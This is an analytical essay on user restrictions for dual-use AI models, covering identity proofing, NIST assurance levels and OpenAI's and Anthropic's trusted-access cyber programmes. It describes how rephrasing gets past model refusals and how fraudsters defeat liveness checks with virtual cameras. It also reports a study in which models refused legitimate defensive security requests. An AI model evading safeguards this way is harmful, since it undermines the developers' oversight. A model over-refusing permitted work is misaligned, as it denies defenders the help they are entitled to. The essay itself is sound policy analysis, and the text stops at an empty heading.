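# Restricting who may use an AI model when its tasks cannot be restricted

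## Why developers restrict users when they cannot restrict tasks

Companies that build general-purpose AI models place user restrictions on some of them, limiting which people or organisations may use a model, whatever they ask it to do. Some models are available only to individuals who have proved their identity, or to researchers whose work the company has vetted. Others are available only to enterprise customers, or to people and firms in permitted countries.

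Developers resort to restricting users largely because a request often does not show its purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI opened a programme for security professionals. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come before a patch or before an attack. The word "my" proves nothing, since anyone can paste in somebody else's code. Defenders and attackers also want the same answer, a list of weaknesses and where they are. Such work is usually called dual-use because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's conduct rules for the people it admits forbid, among other things, dual-use activities "carried out with malicious intent", but this rule is hard to apply because the text of a request often does not show intent.

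### Safety cases and the context of use

A developer that cannot sort requests by reading them will find it hard to say whether its model is safe to release. Safety engineers answer such questions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 and many other industries followed. Under the standard definition it quotes, a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

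*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (how much risk is tolerable), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). In its illustrative sketch for an AI model, the risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. Nobody could say whether a model meets such a target without knowing the scope, because the same model might meet it when only twelve screened researchers can use it and miss it when anyone with a free account can.

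The user population can affect a risk assessment even when misuse is not the main worry. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own, and applied this argument to "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not establish which teams that covered, for what work, or whether it included all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers' estimate of how much harm the model was in a position to do depended on the answer.

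Driverless cars show what a well-stated context looks like. California's rules define this context, the "operational design domain", as the conditions in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", such as area, road type, speed and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025. It is broad, covering every road type, every speed limit, all hours, and rain and fog. But it ends at the edge of a mapped area and excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. If the car meets conditions outside its limits, its software must be able to bring it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition.

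Regulators elsewhere have taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless vehicles and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the vehicles' performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

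Waymo's list works because sensors and operators can detect conditions such as ice, and nobody has a reason to disguise an icy road as a dry one.

A general-purpose model has no such list for its tasks. People bring it contracts, tax returns, virology homework and broken software in any order. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that without a defined operating envelope, the risk of general models is "intractable" to evaluate because they have too many applications. Khlaaf compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf still holds developers responsible for assessing risk, and proposes that they name one application, assess its risks, and repeat the process for each further intended use.

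The list is missing partly because developers choose to sell general-purpose models, when a firm could sell one that only reviews contracts. But narrowing the product would not solve the problem in OpenAI's example. A model sold only to find flaws in software would have a clearly stated task, but that task serves both defence and attack. Risk management also has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the available methods for identifying misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities change with the prompt and the attached tools. It also says that most organisations do not work through misuse scenarios systematically.

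A developer can avoid much of this if the model is too weak to do the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this argument an inability safety case and distinguishes it from the case a developer must make once the dangerous capability exists, which has to rest on safeguards. The developer then needs to say something definite about context. Buhl and colleagues expect that the context for frontier models will often be a large public using the system in open-ended ways, but they also count who can access the model among the key elements of context. The developer can still list the users even though it cannot list the tasks.

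### Task restrictions and user restrictions

The older approach is task restriction, which limits what a model will do regardless of who asks. Developers enforce these limits by training the model to refuse, by running classifiers (automated filters that block risky requests or outputs), or by designing a product that offers only certain functions. This works fairly well for openly harmful requests, such as asking for help stealing passwords. Dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, are harder to restrict because developers cannot see the user's purpose.

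One option is to judge requests by their wording, but users can get around this by rephrasing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". A person who learns to write like an engineer can therefore get the answer, whatever they plan to do with it. Later work suggests that this weakness has persisted since o3. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that holds the task fixed while varying the apparent intent, found that models reversed their behaviour after minor rephrasing.

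The other option is to judge the answer, as Yuan and colleagues propose and as OpenAI did when training GPT-5. Each response to a safety-related request gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, while a cautious answer that offers some real help can still score well. When asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed to fire-safety standards and licensed professionals. In OpenAI's experiments, the method improved safety on dual-use requests and made the models more helpful overall. But it gives the model no way to distinguish a licensed pyrotechnician from a bomber, so both get the same general advice instead of the figures.

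Treating all users alike can block a lot of legitimate work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a US collegiate competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals, and 43.8% of those about system hardening, the work of closing off weaknesses before an attack. Models have changed a great deal since, so these rates are out of date, but a stranger finding remains more relevant. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing the mention from those same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%.

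Campbell and colleagues treat this as a defect, and for the students it was one. But attackers can also claim to be authorised, so a model that took such claims at face value could be misused by anyone willing to lie. For authorisation to count, someone who has verified it must convey it to the model from outside the conversation.

Restricting users lets a developer offer a capability to some people while withholding it from others. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how GPT-5.5 responded when two accounts sent an identically worded request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. With the ordinary safeguards in place, the model would not write one and offered safer help, such as a tool to find affected versions. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted, the same model wrote it. Anthropic separates access by product.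 According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

In programmes that verify users, a user's status mostly decides which task restrictions apply. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI as moving away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets access. That is right about the emphasis but slightly oversimplifies the mechanism, because vetted users still face task restrictions. GPT-5.5 refused when they asked it to run an attack against a live target, and OpenAI continues to block them from stealing credentials and deploying malware.

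Task restrictions and user restrictions leave different gaps. Task restrictions miss harmful work that looks like permitted work, including projects split into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes this weakness in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). User restrictions alone do not limit what people do once they are admitted. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its enterprise programme, says that identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards.

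Task restrictions and user restrictions have different gaps, so they need different tests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one team that tries to prompt a model past its refusals and filters, and a separate team that tries to get round the identity checks that stop a banned user from returning. Some ways of defeating an identity check are illegal to try, so the paper relies on expert judgement for those. The evidence for a user restriction is likely to be weaker than the evidence for a filter, because testers can attack a filter as often as they like.

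### Five assumptions behind every user restriction

When a developer relies on knowing its users, it takes five things to be true of each of them.

1. The identity is real. This fails when an applicant presents stolen documents and the developer admits a name that belongs to someone else. Establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it is called identity proofing.
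2. The identified person operates the account. A thief who tricks a vetted researcher into giving up a password has passed no check and has the researcher's access anyway. The defence here is authentication, the check at each login that the person holds the account's credentials. From June 2026 OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on logins that resist this kind of trickery.
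3. That person has acceptable aims. A security consultant may apply under a true name, with a true employer, in order to break into a former client's network. Every document is in order.
4. Those aims stay acceptable. A biologist whom a developer admitted in good faith may lose a job a year later and come to want revenge. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point about laboratory staff: vetting may not reliably predict future malicious intent.
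5. Access and outputs stay with that person. An admitted engineer lends a login to a contractor, or emails a finished piece of attack code to a friend. In the case of the email the friend never touches the model, and the code works just as well.

All five assumptions have to hold at once, and a strong check on one does little to confirm the others. A perfect passport scan does not show that the consultant is honest, and a clean record does not stop a thief from using the account. Some assumptions are also easier to test than others. A developer can inspect documents and login keys, but to judge applicants' aims it must rely mainly on what they say and what their past suggests.

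Many restrictions use a substitute for users' aims instead of testing them directly. A country rule treats location as a sign of risk, though the Frontier Model Forum says sanctions lists will often match actual threats imperfectly. Under an enterprise-only rule, the developer looks at the company that signs the contract, but the person writing the requests may be an employee it has never heard of.

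A developer also approves a user only once, while the account can stay open for years. Waymo's car can keep checking the road for ice, but a developer has to monitor how an account is used to notice that the user's aims have changed or that someone else is now typing. Some customers have arrangements under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its more permissive models may come with limits on such arrangements, especially for customers who reach the models through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI may know less about who the user is and what the request is for.

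## What an identity check proves

An identity check tests the first assumption behind a user restriction, which is that the applicant's identity is real. OpenAI and Anthropic run their checks remotely, through the camera on the applicant's phone or computer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which federal agencies follow and private companies may adopt. The guidelines divide an identity check into three steps. Resolution means collecting enough details to pick out one person. Validation means confirming that the documents and details are genuine, and verification means confirming that they belong to the applicant.

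### The steps of a remote check

The applicant first photographs an identity document. The software should accept only a live photo of the physical document, since anyone can edit a saved image before uploading it.

Next, the software looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong layout, missing security features, or printed text that doesn't match the machine-readable strip. A camera picks up less than an official who can hold and tilt the card, so the guideline also requires the service to check the applicant's identity number and other core details against the issuer's records or another reliable database, and to confirm that the person is not dead. This catches a forger who invents a person, but it may miss one who copies a real person's details onto a card with a new photograph.

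The applicant then takes a selfie, and the software checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows the camera something else, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a video playing on another screen. Liveness tests look for this by analysing the image or by asking the applicant to do something. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's picture with prepared footage, so the service also has to look for signs that the picture did not come from a real camera.

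Face-matching software scores how similar the selfie is to the portrait on the document and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold. It can make a false match, accepting pictures of two different people, or a false non-match, rejecting two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software reject more legitimate applicants.

Some services also compare the new face with every face they already hold. A developer might use this search to catch a banned user who returns under another name. NIST's guideline makes the search optional and allows one false match per 1,000 searches. A developer that verified a million people could therefore flag 1,000 of them by mistake, with twins the most obvious example. The guideline forbids refusing anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it.

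In watchlist screening, which is separate from NIST's three steps, the service compares the applicant's name and other details with lists such as government sanctions lists. This screening mistakenly flags some people with common names and passes dangerous people whom no government has listed.

Finally, the service approves the applicant, refuses, or asks for more evidence. The guideline also requires the service to send a notice to an address or phone number it has confirmed, so that a victim of identity theft might find out. Temoshok and colleagues advise against telling rejected applicants which detail failed, because a fraudster could use the answer to correct stolen data. As a result, an honest applicant with an outdated address also gets no explanation.

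### Assurance levels

NIST's guideline sorts checks into three identity assurance levels.

Level 1 requires one piece of evidence, which can be just a student card or a phone account, and some sign that it belongs to the applicant. The applicant can show this by returning a code sent to the phone number on record, and face matching is optional. The level is meant to stop bots from enrolling in bulk and anyone from enrolling under a made-up identity.

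Level 2 also requires two documents, at least one of them as strong as a driving licence, or a single document with a digital signature that the service can verify, such as the one in a passport's chip. In a remote check, the applicant must prove ownership of every document. Level 2 is meant to resist basic forgeries, stolen documents and attacks on particular victims.

Level 3 adds a trained agent, who meets the applicant in person or over video at a kiosk the service controls. The service also keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image or fingerprint, which it can use if someone loses access to the account or denies having opened it.

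On this scale, a photographed driving licence and a selfie would reach only level 1 on their own. A passport alone can reach level 2 only if the service reads its signed data, which an ordinary photograph does not capture.

### Error rates

The guideline sets a limit for each kind of error:

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Document test accepts a fake | 10% of fakes |
| Document test rejects a genuine document | 10% of genuine documents |
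| Face match accepts the wrong person (false match) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face match rejects the right person (false non-match) | 1 in 100 |
| Liveness test accepts an impostor's presentation attack | under 7% of attacks |
| Duplicate search finds the wrong person | 1 in 1,000 searches |

The limit for fake documents is a thousand times looser than the limit for false matches. This matters because a forger who puts their own photograph on a fake licence will pass both the face match and the liveness test, so only the document test and the lookup can catch them. At the 10% limit, someone who tried five fakes would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one past the document test, assuming the attempts were independent.

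The 10% figure comes from an earlier test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which recommended choosing systems with error rates below that level. NIST then adopted the recommendation, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

More recent DHS tests suggest that many products would struggle to meet it. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, the department tested seven document-checking systems on identity documents from Maryland and California and on fakes from a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five accepted too many fakes. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

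Face matching went much better. The department tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, although three rejected the right person more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* describes a harder test, in which the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document. The median system then made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 had acceptable rates. This test is more realistic for theft, because a criminal with several stolen passports would pick one that looked plausible. If a system at NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 got worse by the same factor, it would accept about one such impostor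 in 900.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, of 12 liveness systems that only analysed the image, one met the threshold for presentation attacks, letting through 1.7% of them. Of the six that asked users to do something, one stopped every attack in the test but turned away about 6% of real people.

Identity checks can also reject legitimate applicants from some groups more often than those from others. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five commercial services on 3,991 people. One wrongly rejected about 10.5% of applicants, with no clear difference between groups, though the margin of error was ±4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. NIST's guideline now requires that no demographic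 group's face-matching error rate be more than 25% higher than the overall rate.

DHS published its results without naming the vendors, and those that later identified themselves had done well. The results therefore cannot be used to judge how well the identity check for any particular AI model works.

### Know your customer, and knowing a company

Checking customers in this way comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC). The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, so that investigators could follow criminal money. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to verify the identity of people opening accounts. In a full KYC check, the bank also assesses how risky the customer is and then watches whether later transactions fit what it knows about them.

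A developer that borrows the method lacks some of the bank's advantages. A bank can see how much money moved and which account received it, but a developer often can't tell what a request is for.

Identity checks also rely on earlier ones. Under NIST's guideline, a bank account can serve as evidence of identity because the bank has already checked its owner. This saves effort, but a false identity that fooled a bank can then help its holder pass the next check.

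Companies need a different process, since a company has no face to match and NIST's guideline covers only human beings. A bank asks whether the firm appears in an official register, who its beneficial owners are (the people who ultimately own or control it), and whether the person filling in the form has authority to act for it. Under a rule that US banks had to follow from 2018, the beneficial owners were anyone who owned at least 25% of the firm, plus one person with significant control. Checking the register exposes a firm that does not exist, but a shell company set up for someone under sanctions can have valid registration papers, and only the question about owners would expose it. The question about authority is meant to stop a stranger from applying in the name of a real firm.

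### The checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its advanced models through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to call a model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that, at first, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. One willing person could therefore have verified about four organisations a year with a passport, and more by also using a driving licence.

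OpenAI has since tightened the rule. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person could verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts could lead to blocked access. Because the limit now applies to each person rather than each document, OpenAI has to recognise the same person across different documents, but it does not explain how it does this.

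Depending on the product, OpenAI may check a person, a business, or both. For a business, it asks for the legal name, address and intended use. It may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant has authority to complete the check. It may compare the answers with official records and screen the business for risk. Its published list of requested information does not mention beneficial owners, though the screening might cover them. Rejected applicants keep the access they already had, but OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result.

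Ordinary users may also have to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for government identification to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to verify users' identities. As of June 2026, Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* gave only broad reasons for a check: access to "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. Users therefore cannot easily predict what will trigger one. Persona holds the document images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Users who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic to review their case.

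Passing an identity check does not protect an account from a ban. Anthropic says it may ban a newly verified user for reasons that include being under 18, creating the account from an unsupported location, and repeatedly violating its usage policy.

Both companies accept passports, driving licences and national identity cards, and OpenAI also lists residence permits and employment authorisation cards. A driving licence generally does not show its holder's nationality, so passing the check may be of little use for a rule that depends on citizenship.

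Neither company accepts photocopies, scans or digital identity cards, including driving licences stored on a phone. Refusing scans makes sense, because they are easy to alter. Refusing all digital cards is harder to reconcile with NIST's guideline, whose strongest category of evidence relies on digital signatures that software can verify. Because they accept only physical documents, the companies rely on the kind of test that did worst in the DHS trials, unless they also read passport chips, which neither mentions doing.

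### What fraudsters try

Persona (2026) analysed slightly more than 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its liveness checks for reasons linked to fraud. The selfies came from Persona's customers in many industries, so the results are not specific to attacks on AI companies.

Most of the attempts were crude. Presentation attacks made up 86.2% of them, and 76.5% of all the rejected selfies contained no AI-generated imagery. The largest group was 17.9 million presentation attacks without AI, such as a photograph of a real person held up to the camera. Another 5.4 million presentation attacks used AI. About 3.8 million attempts were injection attacks, most of which used videos of real people. According to Persona, many of these videos come from people whom fraudsters have tricked or paid. In 82% of injection attacks, the fraudster used a basic virtual camera, a free program anyone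 can download that passes off a recording as a live feed.

Persona sells the checks that produced these numbers, and its report recommends the kind of layered detection it offers. Persona acknowledges that the figures count attempts, so one gang with a bot can add hundreds of thousands. It also acknowledges that it treated every rejection in the sample as fraud, although its customers set their own thresholds and a selfie that one company rejects might pass at another.

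A larger problem is that the sample contains only failed attempts. It leaves out any deepfake good enough to pass, so AI could play a much bigger part in successful fraud than in the rejected attempts. No one can work out from the 27 million how many fakes got through. Persona says it tends to see high-quality AI selfies and injection attacks when the target is valuable, and a model that can write working attack code may well be such a target.

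### What a pass leaves open

Even a perfect identity check does not reveal why the applicant wants the model, because someone planning a first crime can have a valid passport and appear on no watchlist. Temoshok and colleagues say that an organisation may use identity proofing when it decides whether someone is suitable for a service, but their guideline does not cover that decision.

Passing an identity check also doesn't show that someone is skilled. A developer might want to give a permissive cybersecurity model to an experienced malware analyst and withhold it from someone who could damage a hospital network by accident, but both can pass the same check. OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept documents that might indicate a profession, such as employee badges and student cards, as proof of identity. This is reasonable because official identity cards are generally harder to forge, but it means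 that developers need a separate source of evidence about skill.

An identity check does give the developer someone to hold responsible. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of an online control that changes how much water a dam releases, where the operator needs to know afterwards who gave the command. The prospect of being traced may deter some people who would misuse an anonymous account, and a verified identity gives investigators a place to start.

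That benefit depends on the verified person continuing to use the account, which the check cannot ensure. The link between the verified person and the actual user is especially weak in OpenAI's organisation check, because a whole organisation can get access to a model after one person shows a passport. From the first day, most requests may come from colleagues whose documents OpenAI has never seen.

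## How trusted-access programmes admit users

Applicants to trusted-access programmes have to prove who they are and explain what work they do and why the public model is not enough. The people and organisations that pass get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic both opened such programmes for cybersecurity in the first half of 2026. OpenAI started with individuals who could prove their identity, and Anthropic with organisations it had picked itself. By the end of the year both ran tiered schemes that took applications.

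### OpenAI's programme from February to August 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose safeguards could hinder legitimate security work. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated check would have fewer requests blocked. Teams that wanted a more permissive model had to express interest in an invitation-only programme.

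In April OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. But at first it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted, so it was still deciding who could use that model.

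GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI intended it to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. When given the live-target request that GPT-5.5 refused even from vetted users, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and used it to break into a test server.

By then OpenAI was using the name Daybreak for its cybersecurity products, and in August it divided trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the external filters that could cause refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading general model, but did not change the refusals trained into the model itself. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

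OpenAI built its own test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting round a login. The test counts whether a model answers, regardless of quality. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. Blue approval therefore made little difference for this kind of work, and access depended almost entirely on getting Red approval. In tests of quality, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but scored lower at finding flaws and writing them up. It also scored lower on a harder attack-building test at the test's standard length. Much of the benefit to Red customers came from fewer refusals.

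OpenAI has widened the range of work it allows approved users to do. In May it said it still blocked credential theft for these users. In August it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber complying with a request for a tool to get past the Mac's password store and decrypt Chrome's cookies, the files that keep a person logged in to websites. Professional testers do this on machines they have permission to attack, but a thief could use the same tool, so at this tier OpenAI depends heavily on having admitted the right people.

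### What approval unlocks

Approval applies model by model. By late 2026, after the release of GPT-6.2, OpenAI gave the following access:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation | Reduced refusals |
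| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The programme began with individuals, but they can now apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but Red now goes to businesses, with a few exceptions that nobody can apply for. Blue does not yet reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher who passes every check gets the same model as someone who never applied. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

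Access to GPT-6 Cyber is even narrower. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI would start with a small number of approved customers because of the damage the model could do in the wrong hands. Approved customers must also register the internet addresses they will connect from, so a stolen account key works only from those addresses.

A company applies through one of its administrators. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the account it plans to use. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours a firm whose products protect thousands of others over, for example, a school district that wants to test its own network, though the school district may be just as honest. This criterion has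 little to do with whether an applicant is dangerous. OpenAI lists no certificate or qualification that would prove an applicant's skill, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

After a customer is approved, its administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and the user must then turn it on for the request. This partly fixes a weakness of OpenAI's ordinary organisation check, which can give a whole company access to a model after checking one person's passport. With Daybreak, someone has at least chosen which employees get access. But the administrator works for the customer, and a careless one could enable everyone.

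The terms limit use to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and forbid reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. Security firms that want to use the model for clients must join a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, KPMG and CrowdStrike. As OpenAI explains in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner does the work and the client does not get access to the model. OpenAI can then vet a few dozen partners instead of their many clients, but it relies on those partners to know whose network they are attacking and whether the client has the right to authorise the attack.

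### Security keys, lost access and unrecorded use

Vetted accounts are worth stealing, so OpenAI has tightened its login rules. In August it announced that all individual accounts in Daybreak would need hardware security keys from 1 September, and it later gave existing users until 1 October to comply. A hardware key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. It checks which site is asking, so a fake login page cannot collect anything that works on the real one. OpenAI accepts only certified keys that identify their hardware model when the user registers them and whose secret the user cannot copy to another device. OpenAI does not accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager.

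The rule protects well against a stranger who tricks a researcher into revealing a password, but it doesn't stop a researcher from lending the key to a colleague.

Organisations follow a separate process. In May OpenAI let them simply attest that their own login systems resisted phishing, so a company with access to a more dangerous model could face a looser check than a freelancer. OpenAI now verifies an organisation's security set-up itself before turning on GPT-6 Cyber.

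Individuals can lose OpenAI's approval for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account, they must repeat the identity check and apply again, and approval is not guaranteed. Support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. A user locked out of every login method can recover the account with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait. These rules check whether the account remains secure, but not whether its owner still has the job or intentions that OpenAI approved.

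Both companies also have special rules for customers whose requests they do not record. OpenAI handles "zero data retention" separately from Daybreak approval, and projects with zero retention must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic at first required members of its cybersecurity programme to keep data retention on, and told customers with zero retention to create a separate workspace. It now retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and plans to replace this for some customers with automated monitoring of records that stay in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, eligible members who already had zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. These members use the model with reduced safeguards, so Anthropic has the most reason to record their requests.

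### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic began by giving access to partners it had chosen. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

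These organisations qualified because much of the world relies on their systems, so fixing a flaw at Microsoft also protects people outside Glasswing. They are also well-known institutions with a lot to lose, so they are unlikely to misuse a model deliberately, though this reveals little about whether an individual employee would. The choice also had commercial effects. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry, and that AI companies now helped decide who had it.

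Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was expanding the programme further alongside US government partners, with a focus on critical infrastructure and strict security requirements for members.

Security professionals outside this group could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The check could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved the same afternoon. One success is weak evidence of how the programme treats applicants in general, especially since people whom Anthropic turned down have less reason to post about it.

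On 9 June Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 available to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the models differ in that classifiers monitor Fable's conversations for dangerous cybersecurity work. When the classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, which it calls a safety margin. A trick that gets past the classifiers will often unblock only requests in this margin, while the dangerous ones remain blocked.

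The pairing makes a wide margin easier to justify, because the defenders it blocks can use another model. But in June, most of them could use only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Access to Mythos was limited to the chosen partners, and even they lost it temporarily after a US government order on 12 June led Anthropic to suspend both products. Access to Mythos returned first for a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

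Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the public product may now look for software flaws but not write attacks that exploit them, and that Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their scores shows roughly how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a science benchmark about two months later, the 5.2 versions were less than one point apart, at 75.3% and 74.6%. The tests differ, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the filters improved.

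Applications for Mythos itself opened in October, when Anthropic split the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits the scheme to paying customers on personal or corporate plans. When version 5.2 arrived in November, Mythos was still reserved for vetted organisations. Its price had fallen from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word), and at that price vetting keeps far more people away from Mythos than cost does.

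*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic also began to build Mythos into security products that defenders already use. Like OpenAI's partner scheme, this lets more people benefit from the model than have direct access to it.

### Biology programmes

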